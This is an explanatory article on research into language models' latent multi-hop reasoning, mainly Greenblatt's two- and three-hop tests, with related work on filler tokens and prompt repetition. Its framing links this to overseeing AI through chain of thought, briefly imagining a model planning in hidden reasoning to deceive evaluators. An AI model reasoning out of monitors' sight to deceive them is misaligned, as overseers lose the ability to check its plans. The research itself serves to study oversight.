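# Greenblatt's test of two- and three-hop latent reasoning on natural facts

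## Two-hop questions and what earlier studies found, 2024 to 2025

Latent multi-hop reasoning is a language model's ability to combine two or more facts it has learned without writing out any steps. The usual test is a question that leaves one fact unstated. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model has to recall that Stevie Wonder sang the song and that his mother was Lula. Around New Year 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published such a test in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered up to 60% of his two-hop questions correctly, while OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, answered fewer than 10%.

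People who work on AI safety care about latent reasoning because they hope to supervise AI systems largely by reading what the systems write while they work. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, argued that weak latent reasoning might make AI agents easier to oversee, since the agents could then plan only in text that a person can read. They later granted that trivia questions are an imperfect stand-in for the reasoning that worries people. A model working out how to deceive its evaluators might have most of the relevant facts in its prompt, so it would not need to recall two unrelated ones.

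### From tokens to hops

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state or activation, and passes these lists through a stack of layers in a fixed order. Each layer rewrites the list at every position in the text, drawing on the lists at earlier positions. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for each token in its vocabulary and uses those probabilities to pick the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. A ten-token answer takes ten passes, and the input to each includes whatever the model has written so far.

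Chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, uses that loop. When asked "In which country was the composer of *The Magic Flute* born?", a model that can write out its reasoning can first produce "The composer is Mozart". That sentence becomes part of its input, and the model then only has to recall where Mozart was born. A model that must answer immediately has to identify the composer and then find his birthplace within its activations, before it produces the first word of the answer.

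Each of these lookups is a hop. Mozart, whom the question never names, is the bridge entity, meaning the result of the first hop and the starting point of the second. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) write the two facts as (e₁, r₁, e₂) and (e₂, r₂, e₃), where e₂ is the bridge entity and each r is a relation such as "composer" or "country of birth". The question gives e₁, r₁ and r₂, and the answer is e₃ = r₂(r₁(e₁)).

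### Right answers without the second hop

*The Magic Flute* makes a poor test question because text about the opera often mentions Mozart, Vienna and Austria. A model could answer "Austria" from this memorised association without recalling where Mozart came from. Researchers call this a shortcut. Guessing is another shortcut, because a model that always answers "Germany" or "Austria" when asked for a composer's country will be right fairly often.

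A harder question to shortcut is "Which element has as its atomic number the number of squares on a chessboard?" The answer is gadolinium, element 64. Chessboards and gadolinium rarely appear on the same page, and with more than a hundred elements to choose from, a guess will seldom be right. Even here, one might object that "squares on a chessboard" and "64" are so nearly synonyms that the first hop barely counts. Greenblatt makes the same objection to questions about "the 17th US president". That phrase introduces Andrew Johnson so often that a model can treat it as another name for him, which leaves only one real hop.

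A single model can also use both shortcuts and real two-hop reasoning. Balesni and colleagues cite Jack Lindsey and others, who traced the internal computations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 and found both. A correct answer to a question like the one about Mozart is therefore weak evidence of which one the model used.

### Looking for the bridge entity inside the model

In February 2024 Yang and colleagues tried to get round this by examining the model's hidden states instead of its answers. If a model identifies Stevie Wonder as a step towards answering "Lula", some trace of him should appear there. They used the public database Wikidata to build TwoHopFact, a dataset of 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, such as "mother of song's singer" or "president of anthem's country". They ran it on the three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. These models date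 from 2023, so the results are now out of date.

For the first hop, the researchers took the hidden state at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" and converted it into token probabilities, as the model does after its last layer. They used the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder" as a score for how strongly the model was recalling him. Then they changed the phrase so that it no longer referred to Wonder, for instance to "the singer of 'Thriller'", and checked whether the original phrase scored higher. If the phrase had no effect, the original would score higher half the time. At the best layer, it scored higher 71% of the time in the 7B model, 72% in the 13B and 78% in the 70B. Changing the relation instead of the song ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'") gave 63%, 64% and 76%. Both tests showed clear evidence of the first hop, and the evidence was stronger in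 larger models.

The second hop needed a more roundabout test. If the model uses its recall of Stevie Wonder to find his mother, then stronger recall should make its response to "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" more like its response to "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Yang and colleagues measured that likeness with a consistency score,

−½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the model's next-token probabilities for the one-hop and two-hop prompts, and H is cross-entropy, which is smaller the more closely two distributions match. They nudged the hidden state in the direction that raised the recall score fastest and watched whether consistency rose or fell. Again chance is 50%. Consistency rose in 64% of cases for the 7B model, 65% for the 13B and 61% for the 70B. A model ten times larger was no better at using the bridge entity once it had found it.

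Both tests were positive in roughly 40% of cases, against 25% by chance. But with the song swapped, the 7B model peaked at 46%, and two unrelated tests with success rates of 71% and 64% would both succeed about 45% of the time. The researchers found strong evidence of the full two-hop route for up to 23% of prompt types, and almost none for others.

The study could not settle whether the pathway it looked for determines the model's answer, as the researchers acknowledged. A model may represent Stevie Wonder internally and still produce "Lula" for some other reason. The researchers also thought their figures might be a lower bound, since they tracked the hops one layer at a time and real models may spread the work over many layers. They connected the second hop's lack of improvement in larger models with an earlier finding by Ofir Press and others. As models grew, their knowledge of single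 facts improved faster than their ability to combine them, so the share of questions on which a model knew both facts and still failed did not shrink.

The same five researchers studied the problem again in November 2024, this time by scoring answers. Their new dataset, SOCRATES, left out questions open to shortcuts, such as those where the starting entity and the answer might have appeared together in training text. They measured how often a model that knew both single facts also answered the two-hop question correctly. The best models of late 2024 did so about 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year, as in a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in Scarlett Johansson's birth year.

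It is hard to call that either a success or a failure. The 80% shows that removing shortcuts does not make latent reasoning vanish, which a sceptic might well have expected. But an ability that works for countries and almost never for years is a long way from general, and any single average over such questions mostly reflects which bridges the author happened to choose. (Greenblatt would later build most of his questions around numbers and years, the less promising end of this range.)

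### Teaching models invented facts

Filtering can only remove the shortcuts that a researcher thinks of. Balesni and colleagues, whose paper also first appeared in November 2024, instead invented facts about fictional people, so a model could not already have memorised the connections between them.

They made up 693 chains of the form "The spouse of Russ is Hay. The birth city of Hay is Showing", and used them to fine-tune (further train) four models: Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. For 450 of the chains, the training data included the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered both with and without CoT, to teach the models the task. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, each in its own document, and the two-hop question appeared only in the test. With thirty paraphrases of every question and answer, the training set had 68,580 pairs.

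The models learned the single facts perfectly. With CoT, they also did well on the unseen two-hop questions, although GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o mini. Without CoT, all four models scored at chance, even though every test prompt opened with twenty solved examples and the researchers restricted Llama and Qwen to valid answers.

Accuracy can miss partial knowledge, because a model might raise the probability of the right city without making it the top choice. So the researchers also measured the loss, which falls as the model gives the correct answer more probability. For the two models where they could compute it, the loss on correct answers was almost the same as the loss on answers shuffled at random. As far as this test could detect, being able to name Russ's wife and her birthplace did not help a model answer where Russ's wife was born. The researchers called this the two-hop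 curse, after the "reversal curse", an earlier finding that a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically learn "B is A".

They tried to fix this in two ways. A model's layers run in a fixed order, so a second-hop fact stored in an earlier layer than the first-hop fact would come too early to be used. They therefore trained the model in stages and confined each kind of fact to chosen layers, with first-hop facts before second-hop facts. The loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance. They also rewarded the model during training for representing the bridge entity in its hidden states. The model learned to do this for the chains it trained on but not for new ones, and accuracy without CoT did not improve.

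Llama did answer some two-hop questions without CoT in two other setups. In one, both facts of a chain appeared in the same training document. In the other, the model had no fine-tuning, and the facts were in the prompt among ten unrelated chains. Neither result is clean evidence that the model can chain two memorized facts. If "Russ" and "Showing" occur in one document, the model can learn to link them directly and skip Hay, as the paper suggests. When the facts are in the prompt, the model doesn't need to recall them. In the same-document setup, accuracy dropped but stayed above chance when facts about three other chains were placed between the two facts. With ten chains in between, accuracy fell to chance, though the loss remained a little better than random.

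In the more surprising experiment, from the 2025 revision, only the first fact was synthetic. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B, for example, that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked about the creator of her favourite language. The model knew from its original training that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 small sets of invented facts, the model recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the natural ones about 65% of the time, and it answered the two-hop questions without CoT about 20% of the time. Shortcuts cannot explain the result, because no text connects Hassan-Virtanen with Odersky.

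A score of 20 per cent is modest, a little under a third of what the model could have achieved by combining every pair of facts it knew. It was still enough to overturn the first version's conclusion that language models "lack a general capability for latent two-hop reasoning". The revision calls the same models definitely capable of it. The researchers ruled out differences in learning rate, number of training rounds and paraphrasing as the cause, but had no full explanation. They tested only the case where the invented fact came first, so their data don't fully support their summary that two facts will combine as long as one is natural.

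A later result suggests that the order does matter. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on artificial symbols. The models could combine a new first fact with a second fact that had already served as a second hop in training, but failed whenever the second fact had appeared only on its own. If large models behave the same way, that would fit the Scala result, since a fact about a well-known programming language could serve as a second hop in many places in ordinary text, while for the unseen chain, the training data never used Hay's birthplace that way.

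Balesni and colleagues also measured how much CoT helps on real-world questions, using 71,569 questions compiled by Eden Biran and others. They counted only questions where the model knew both single facts, and dropped those it could answer from an incomplete version of the question. The first version of the paper covered nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B, and the revised version covered 19. Every model did far better with CoT than without. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open model in the set, scored zero without CoT in around half of the question categories, but had at least some success in most of them with CoT. Balesni and colleagues suspected that even the successes without CoT came partly from memory of facts that had appeared together in the training text. They left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o-series because it is not always possible to stop those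 from thinking before they answer, so the results describe ordinary chat models of 2024 and early 2025.

By the end of 2025, researchers could measure latent reasoning with natural or synthetic facts, but both had drawbacks. Natural facts are the ones that matter in practice, but they allow shortcuts, and a model that answers correctly may have remembered the answer. Synthetic facts avoid that problem, but a fact learned in fine-tuning may not behave like one learned in pretraining. The same Llama model scored zero or about 20% depending on where its second fact came from, so a zero on invented facts doesn't prove that a model can't combine the facts it already had. Greenblatt, who cites this problem as the reason for building a new dataset, chose natural facts and tried to pick hops so unrelated that a shortcut would be hard to find.

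## How Greenblatt built the test and what each generation of models scored

Nearly all of Greenblatt's questions use a number to link one fact to the next. Numbers are useful for this because they can connect subjects that have nothing else in common. For example, a question can use the number of seats Texas has in the US House of Representatives to specify the year in which someone won the physics Nobel. People have little reason to write about the seats and the winner together.

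### From a seed number to a chain of facts

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, each chain starts from a whole number, usually the answer to a seed question. Some seed questions ask for the atomic number of an element or the age at which a famous person died. Others ask how many seats a US state has in the House of Representatives or in its own legislature. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the rest, which are trivia questions with numerical answers, such as how many plays Shakespeare wrote.

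A template then uses the number to identify an element by its atomic number, a US state by the order in which the states joined the union, or an award winner by year, with 1900 added so that 58 becomes 1958. The awards are Miss America, the four acting Oscars, and the Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry, literature and peace. A seed and one template make a two-hop question.

Further templates lengthen the chain. They can add a step from a state to its motto, flower or number of counties, or from an award winner to the year or day of the month of the winner's birth. County counts and days of the month are whole numbers, so either can start another round. Some questions state the first number directly instead of using a seed.

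| Hops | What the question asks for | What the model has to recall, in order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The element whose atomic number equals Colorado's number of House seats | seats, element |
| 2 | The motto of the 35th state to join the union | state, motto |
| 3 | The flower of the state whose place in the order of joining equals Pushkin's age at death | age, state, flower |
| 3 | The day of the month of birth of the physics laureate for 1900 plus Texas's number of House seats | seats, laureate, day |
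| 4 | The element whose atomic number equals the day of the month of birth of the literature laureate for 1900 plus magnesium's atomic number | atomic number, laureate, day, element |

Greenblatt never uses the same type of template twice in one question, so a question can't go from oxygen to its atomic number and straight back to oxygen. This rule also means that every four-hop question has to pass through a county count or a birthday, because those are the only later facts that yield a number small enough to use again. Both are fairly obscure, so four-hop questions may be harder for reasons besides their length.

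The hop count also leaves out some steps. In the award questions, the model has to add 1900 to the number it has recalled, which Greenblatt does not count as a hop. For a number below 100, this means little more than putting "19" in front of it. Some of the Oscar questions identify the award by ceremony number, as in the 45th Academy Awards, so a model that has not memorised the winners by ceremony number has to convert that number into a year first.

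### Guarding against lucky answers

Greenblatt wanted each template to have so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. He applied the same rule to the bridges, since a model that can guess the result of the first hop only has to do the second. A day of the month, for example, has 31 possible values, so a blind guess is right about 3% of the time. If a question uses a person's age at death to pick one of the fifty states, a model can rule out ages above fifty, but that still leaves a couple of dozen plausible ages, and a guess among them would be right about 4% of the time.

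As evidence that the safeguard worked, Greenblatt points to Claude Haiku 3.5, a small Anthropic model from 2024, which scored very low on two-hop questions even though he presumes it is decent at guessing. A larger model may well guess better than Haiku, which matters a good deal when interpreting a score of 7% but hardly affects one of 60%.

Greenblatt relied mainly on the distance between subjects to prevent memorised shortcuts, and he avoided phrases like "17th US president". He also tried to avoid questions that models could fail for reasons unrelated to reasoning. He left out years in which several people shared a Nobel Prize, since those have no single right answer. A Miss America winner can be the final answer, but he never used her birthday as a further step, because models may not have memorised the birthdays of people who are not consistently famous.

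To check whether Opus 4.5 knew the underlying facts, Greenblatt asked it each hop separately, and it answered 99.7% correctly. When it could reason in writing, it answered 96.8% of the full questions correctly, and more than 95% at each number of hops. He inspected the failures and judged them to be the model's mistakes rather than errors in the dataset, so he treats 96.8% as roughly the highest score a model could reach without written reasoning.

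These checks show that Opus 4.5 knows the facts and can combine them when it writes out its reasoning, so its low scores without CoT must come from the combining step. Yang and colleagues and Balesni and colleagues checked the single facts for each model they scored, but Greenblatt reports that check only for Opus 4.5. Some failures of GPT-4, which is more than two years older, could therefore come from facts it never learned or could not recall reliably.

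The dataset's main weakness is that its questions aren't very diverse. Greenblatt concedes this, though he believes the dataset is the best available for measuring latent reasoning over several hops. Nearly all the questions amount to lookups in a few well-known tables, such as the periodic table and the list of Nobel laureates. A high score shows that a model can chain lookups in those tables, but it is weaker evidence about facts that don't come in numbered lists.

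### The headline scores

Greenblatt counted a response as correct only if it began with the answer, ignoring stock openings such as "the answer is", which the models almost never produced. The table shows his headline scores alongside a rough prediction for three hops, which the next paragraphs explain.

| Model | Released | Two hops | Three hops | Three hops if every hop were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
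| GPT-4 | 2023 | 9.7% | 3.9% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 31% | 7% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 60% | 34% | 46% |

The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini come from runs with filler tokens, which are content-free text between the question and the answer. Without them, Gemini scored 46% on two hops and 18% on three. When Greenblatt compared a wider range of models, he tested each with filler tokens, with the question repeated five times, and with neither, and reported its best score. This slightly inflates the scores of models near the guessing level, because the best of three noisy scores is likely to be a lucky one.

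The improvement on two hops is too large for guessing to explain. Opus 4 scored more than six times the 5% that Greenblatt set as the ceiling for guessing, and Gemini scored twelve times that ceiling. Gemini also did well on a kind of question that the best models had recently failed. In SOCRATES, models nearly always failed when the bridge was a year, and nearly all of Greenblatt's bridges are numbers or people identified by a number. The two datasets differ too much for an exact comparison.

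The evidence for the three-hop claim is weaker. GPT-4's 3.9% is below the guessing ceiling, so it doesn't show that the model could chain three facts. Opus 4's 7% is only slightly above that ceiling. Of the three-hop scores Greenblatt states in his text, only Gemini's 34% clearly shows the ability. His title refers to recent models in the plural, which somewhat overstates the three-hop results, though it fits the two-hop ones.

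Gemini and Opus 4 did worse on three-hop questions than they would have if every hop had the same independent chance p of succeeding. Under that assumption, a model would get a two-hop question right with probability p² and a three-hop question right with probability p³. Gemini's 60% on two hops implies that p is about 0.77, which predicts 46% on three hops, 12 points above its actual score. Opus 4's 31% implies that p is about 0.56, which predicts 17%, 10 points above its actual score. GPT-4 scored slightly above its prediction, but at that level a few lucky guesses would be enough to account for the difference.

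On four-hop questions, every model Greenblatt tested, including Gemini, scored at or near chance. The same arithmetic predicts 36% for Gemini. If the fourth hop had cut its score in the same proportion as the third, which cut it from 60% to 34%, Gemini would still have scored about 19%. Part of the drop may come from the obscure county counts and birthdays in the middle of every four-hop chain, though Gemini did answer some three-hop questions that passed through a county count. The scores fit better with a limit on how many steps a model can take than with a fixed risk of error at each step.

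### Which three-hop questions Gemini got right

Greenblatt lists ten three-hop questions that Gemini answered correctly and ten that it got wrong. Gemini's accuracy on these twenty varied by template, though Greenblatt writes that he sees no very strong pattern. Nine questions identify an award winner by year, and Gemini got eight right. Four identify an Oscar winner by the ceremony's number, and it got all four wrong. The other seven end in a fact about a state, such as its flower or motto, and it got two right.

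Greenblatt shows only twenty questions and does not explain how he picked them. Because he shows equal numbers of successes and failures, the proportions also can't serve as accuracy rates for each template. Still, the difference between eight out of nine and two out of eleven is wide enough to suggest that the 34% averages very different accuracy rates. Gemini may be good at chains that run through a list of prize winners by year and much worse at the rest. This would fit what Greenblatt suspects elsewhere, with low confidence, that Gemini recalls facts about award winners unusually well.

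The uncounted addition does not seem to explain Gemini's errors. All nine questions that identify a winner by year require the model to add 1900, and those are the ones it mostly got right. The ceremony numbers are a more likely cause, since they may force the model to work out a year before it can look up the winner.

### Could Gemini have been reasoning after all?

Much of the result rests on Gemini 3 Pro, which has no setting that turns its reasoning off. Greenblatt reached the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and used prefilling, which means he wrote the opening of the model's reply so that it would continue with the answer instead of reasoning first. He also began every Gemini prompt with twenty solved examples, which greatly reduced how often the model reasoned. He marked any response that contained reasoning as wrong.

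This method could distort the score in either direction. Gemini's developers did not train it to continue a reply someone else had started, so the odd format may have made it perform worse. Counting any reasoning as failure could also lower its score, since it might have answered some of those questions without reasoning. More worryingly, Gemini may sometimes have reasoned without OpenRouter sending the reasoning back, in which case Greenblatt would have counted ordinary written reasoning as latent reasoning. He puts the chance that something like this greatly inflated Gemini's results at a bit less than 10%.

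He has three reasons for keeping the estimate that low. The first is that Gemini failed on four-hop questions. Opus 4.5 answers more than 95% of those questions correctly when it can reason in writing. If Gemini had secretly reasoned at similar quality on even a fifth of them, it would have scored nearly 20%, well above chance.

Greenblatt's second reason is that he limited each response to 20 tokens, which leaves little room for hidden reasoning. The limit alone doesn't rule it out, because a terse model could solve many two-hop questions by fitting a number, a year and a name into 20 tokens. His third reason addresses much of this problem. When he raised the limit well above 20, Gemini's performance did not change substantially. A model that relied on hidden reasoning should have improved, especially on longer chains.

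Together, these points make hidden reasoning an unlikely explanation, though only Google or OpenRouter could rule it out from their own records. If it were the explanation, the two-hop finding would still hold, but in a weaker form. Opus 4's reasoning can be switched off, so its 31% does not depend on prefilling or on what OpenRouter returns. Opus 4's 7% would be almost the only evidence left for the three-hop finding.

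### Why Opus 4 beat Opus 4.5

Opus 4 did better on Greenblatt's questions than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released about six months later and which is generally more capable. This surprised several readers. One pointed out that Opus 4.5 costs a third as much to use and suggested that it may be a smaller model. Another wondered whether two-hop scores correlate with scores on SimpleQA, a test of how well models recall short facts.

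The first suggestion is plausible but hard to check, because Anthropic does not publish its models' sizes, and a company can cut a price for other reasons, such as more efficient hardware. If size is the cause, the problem cannot be missing knowledge, since Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single hops right. A smaller model might have fewer layers in which to finish the second lookup. Or it might recall each fact well enough to answer a direct question but too weakly to pass the result on to another step. The SimpleQA suggestion would fit this last possibility, because a test of harder facts can separate two models that both score near 100% on easy ones.

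Whatever the cause, the reversal complicates the idea that each generation of models reasons better than the last without CoT. Scores rise steeply from GPT-4 to Opus 4 to Gemini 3 Pro, but these models come from three different companies. In the only comparison Greenblatt spells out between successive versions of the same model, the newer version, Opus 4.5, did worse. Predictions based on its release date or general ability would have been wrong.

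In 2026, Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* tested two OpenAI models newer than Gemini 3 Pro on 24 hand-written prompts. It put the limit at roughly two to three hops for GPT-5.6 Sol and four to five for GPT-6 Astra. The prompts are too few and too different from Greenblatt's to extend his series of scores, but the results suggest that some models can now do four-hop reasoning, at which every model he tested had failed.

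## What raises and lowers the scores

Greenblatt used the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler tokens for the headline scores of Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4. The filler tokens nearly doubled Gemini's score on three-hop questions and Opus 4's score on two-hop questions.

| Model | Hops | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 46% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 17% | 31% |
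| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 5% | 7% |

Filler helped Gemini more on three-hop questions than its two-hop gain would suggest. Its two-hop score rose from 46% to 60% with filler. If every hop were equally hard, that would mean filler made each hop about 14% more likely to succeed, which would raise the three-hop score from 18% to 27%. The three-hop score actually rose to 34%. Opus 4's three-hop scores are too close to guessing for the same comparison.

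### Why counting to 300 might help

The model also computes hidden states at filler positions. Attention lets each position use information from earlier ones, so the filler positions can draw on the question, and the position that produces the answer can draw on them. This gives the model several hundred more positions at which to process the question in parallel.

Filler adds positions but not layers, so if the first hop finishes in layer 40, the second still has to fit into the layers above it.

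In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a very small model to decide whether a list contained three entries that added up to zero. The model reached 100% accuracy with a row of dots before the answer but failed without them, even after five times as much training. The dots help because they provide extra positions, each of which can add up one pair of entries in parallel with the others. A later layer can then check for a third entry that cancels the sum.

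The model learned to use the dots only when its training data also contained written solutions that divided the work into independent steps. Solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones were not enough. Drawing on earlier theory, Pfau and colleagues argue that filler helps only with problems that can be divided this way, whereas a long enough CoT can also solve problems that need many steps in sequence.

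Greenblatt thinks filler can help with very sequential problems, such as two-hop questions, where the second recall depends on the first, even though it cannot remove the limit set by the number of layers. One possible reason is that recall is unreliable. When hundreds of positions work on the first hop, one is more likely to finish early enough to leave enough layers for the second.

### From no effect to a reliable one

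Models released before 2024 gained nothing from filler unless researchers had trained them to use it. Pfau and colleagues cite tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than without. In December 2025, Greenblatt reported in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* that newer models can benefit from it. He gave models 907 mostly easy competition maths problems and made them answer immediately. Filler raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%. Rows of dots and 300 words of "lorem ipsum" worked about as well as counting.

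Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, was the earliest model to show a measurable gain, though Greenblatt tested it only with repeated questions. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 did not benefit. Too much filler can reduce the gain. On a set of arithmetic problems, Opus 4.5's score rose from 47% to 59% when the filler counted to 100, but only to 56% when it counted to 1,000.

Greenblatt's prompt told the model that the filler numbers would give it extra space to process the problem. A reader wondered whether this wording, rather than the numbers, caused the gain. Greenblatt tried three variations on Opus 4.5. The score was 51.1% with the original prompt, 50.4% without the explanation, and 51.1% when the prompt called the numbers distractors. When the prompt promised the numbers but he left them out, the score fell to 45.8%, almost the same as without any filler. So the gain came from the numbers, although the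 test doesn't show what the model does with them.

### What researchers found at the filler positions

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examined what DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 compute at filler positions. In one task, the models had to add two recalled numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The researchers converted the hidden state at each filler position into token probabilities, a method similar to that of Yang and colleagues. The first number appeared most strongly at the first few filler positions and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not.

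To check that the answer depended on these hidden states, Brauer and colleagues transplanted what the model had stored at the filler positions for one question into its run on another. In a task with one recalled number, the answer to the first question rose from about 96th to 11th place among the possible outputs, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. In the two-number task, transplanting only the 12 positions where the first number was easiest to read had 93% of the effect of transplanting all the filler positions.

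Filler helped only a little on the two-number task, which gives the clearest picture. DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 21% to 24% and Kimi's from 27% to 35%. DeepSeek gained far more, from 31% to 61%, on small systems of equations in which each value depends on the one before. There, the intermediate values spread out across the filler positions but appeared in the same order of layers as without filler. This supports the idea that filler gives a model more room for its usual calculation without lengthening it.

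In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested filler on 13 models, mostly with arithmetic, and their results only partly fit this account. Opus 4.5's results on four-digit multiplication fit. Its score rose from 72% to 81% when the filler came after the question, but only to 73% when it came before, where the filler positions cannot attend to the question. The open model Qwen3-235B's results on multiplication don't fit. Its score rose from 57% to 61% with filler, and the gain was the same when they blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question.

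In that case, the model cannot have been working on the question at the filler positions. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that filler may change how the model distributes its attention. A gain of less than four points on one task does not outweigh the evidence from the transplants, which show directly that DeepSeek used what it had stored. But the gain means that some of the improvement from filler may not come from extra calculation.

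Filler can also lower scores. Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score fell from 91% to almost zero when the filler was a list of animals, because the model stopped giving short answers. In Greenblatt's maths tests, Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score fell from 53% to 32% with filler, perhaps because it started reasoning more often.

### Does an answer after filler still come from one forward pass?

One reader took Gemini's 60% to be its accuracy in a single forward pass, and was confused to learn later that the prompt contained 300 numbers. Greenblatt replied that it was a single forward pass, with fixed, irrelevant tokens added. He didn't mention the filler in his opening summary because he wanted to keep it simple. He also considered the higher figure more relevant to safety, because a model at work will usually have plenty of tokens it could use for hidden reasoning.

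Greenblatt is right to count answers given with filler as latent reasoning by the usual definition, because the model processes the question and the filler together and never writes down an intermediate result to read back. But the earlier studies of two-hop questions did not use filler, so the scores to compare with theirs are the ones without it, 46% for Gemini and 17% for Opus 4.

### Repeating the question

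Greenblatt found that repeating the question worked about as well as adding filler, and that two-hop accuracy rose smoothly with the number of repeats. Repeats add positions, as filler does, but they also let the model process each word of the question after it has seen the whole question. For example, when the question is which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, the model processes "atomic number" in the first copy before it reaches "Tesla". In the second copy, it has already seen "Tesla" when it processes "atomic number".

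Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) give this explanation in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* and test it on seven models from early 2025 or earlier. Stating the prompt twice significantly improved scores in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly lowered them in none. The effect was largest on a task designed to show it, which lists fifty names and then asks for the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's score on that task rose from 21% to 97%.

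They also padded the prompt with full stops to the same length, but this didn't help. Dots did help in Greenblatt's tests, but most of their models were older or weaker than the ones he found to benefit. In his maths tests, Qwen3-235B gained four points from repeats and only one from filler, whereas Opus 4.5 gained about six from either. Weaker models seem to benefit from repeats even when they can't make much use of filler.

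The two effects can also add up. In *Replay Before You Reply*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that in some models that read both images and text, repeating the question improved reasoning more when a blank image separated the two copies.

### Easier facts helped Opus but not Gemini

The choice of facts matters as much as the prompt. Greenblatt made a second set of two-hop questions from facts he thought would be easier to recall. He dropped the questions about seats in state legislatures and kept only two kinds of second hop, from a number to a chemical element and from a number to a US state. Scores with filler rose from 31% to 52% for Opus 4 and fell from 60% to 53% for Gemini.

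The easier set has no award winners, so Greenblatt suspects that Gemini recalls award winners unusually well. The change also altered the solved examples in the prompt, and Gemini can be erratic, though he doubts that this is the cause.

Gemini scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4 on the original questions, but the two were one point apart on the easier ones. Gemini's large lead may therefore come more from better recall of Oscar and Nobel winners than from better chaining of facts. Opus 4's improvement on the easier questions fits the idea that a model can recall some facts too weakly to chain them.

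### Adding recalled numbers and following tables

Greenblatt used two further tasks to find out what makes chaining hard. In one, models had to add several recalled numbers, such as Rosalind Franklin's age at death and the number of crusades to the Holy Land. A model can recall these numbers in parallel because none of them depends on another.

Models did better at adding facts than at chaining the same number of hops. Gemini answered 89% of two-number sums correctly, compared with 60% of two-hop questions, even though sums also require arithmetic. Recalling two facts at once is evidently easier than recalling one fact and then a second that depends on it.

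Still, the difference was smaller than Greenblatt had expected. He had guessed models would get about half of the five-number sums right. Gemini's mistakes on longer sums were often near misses. With six numbers, it came within 10 of the correct total 75% of the time, although half the totals were 288 or more. Its answers tended to be too low, perhaps because it sometimes left a number out.

In the other task, Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table for each hop, such as a list of years and the physics laureate for each, so the model could follow the chain by matching entries, without recalling any facts. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. Every model had failed at four hops when it had to recall the facts.

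Opus 4.5 can follow three or four links without writing out the steps, as long as every link is in the prompt. A link seems to be harder when the model has to recall the fact from memory. Matching entries in a table is a much simpler task, as Greenblatt points out, so the result is no guide to how models handle trivia. It may be a better guide to cases where the relevant facts are already in the prompt, which Balesni and colleagues thought more likely when a model is planning to deceive someone.

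### Leo Gao's prediction

In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without CoT. He posted two questions based on this prediction on Manifold, a site where people bet on future events. The easier one asks for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the mathematician Leonhard Euler's age at death. The harder one asks which element's atomic number equals the number of faces on a cube plus Euler's age at death. Gao asked people not to post the answer to the first question, to keep it out of training data.

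Greenblatt tried both questions and then wrote many similar ones. On these, he repeated the problem five times for Opus 4.5 and used filler for Gemini.

| Question | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Gao's easier question | 128 out of 128 | 128 out of 128 |
| Similar sums | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Gao's harder question | 0 out of 128 | 80% |
| Similar questions that end in an element | 7.3% | 36.0% |

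On the harder question, Gemini's success rate fell from 80% to 20% without filler. The success rate also somewhat overstates Gemini's ability, since the number of faces on a cube is easier to recall than most of the facts in the similar questions.

The harder kind of similar question adds a step after the sum, going from the number to the name of an element. Gemini scored 53 points lower with that step, and Opus 4.5 scored 78 points lower. The two sets of questions don't use exactly the same facts, but these are still surprisingly large drops for a step that is easy on its own.

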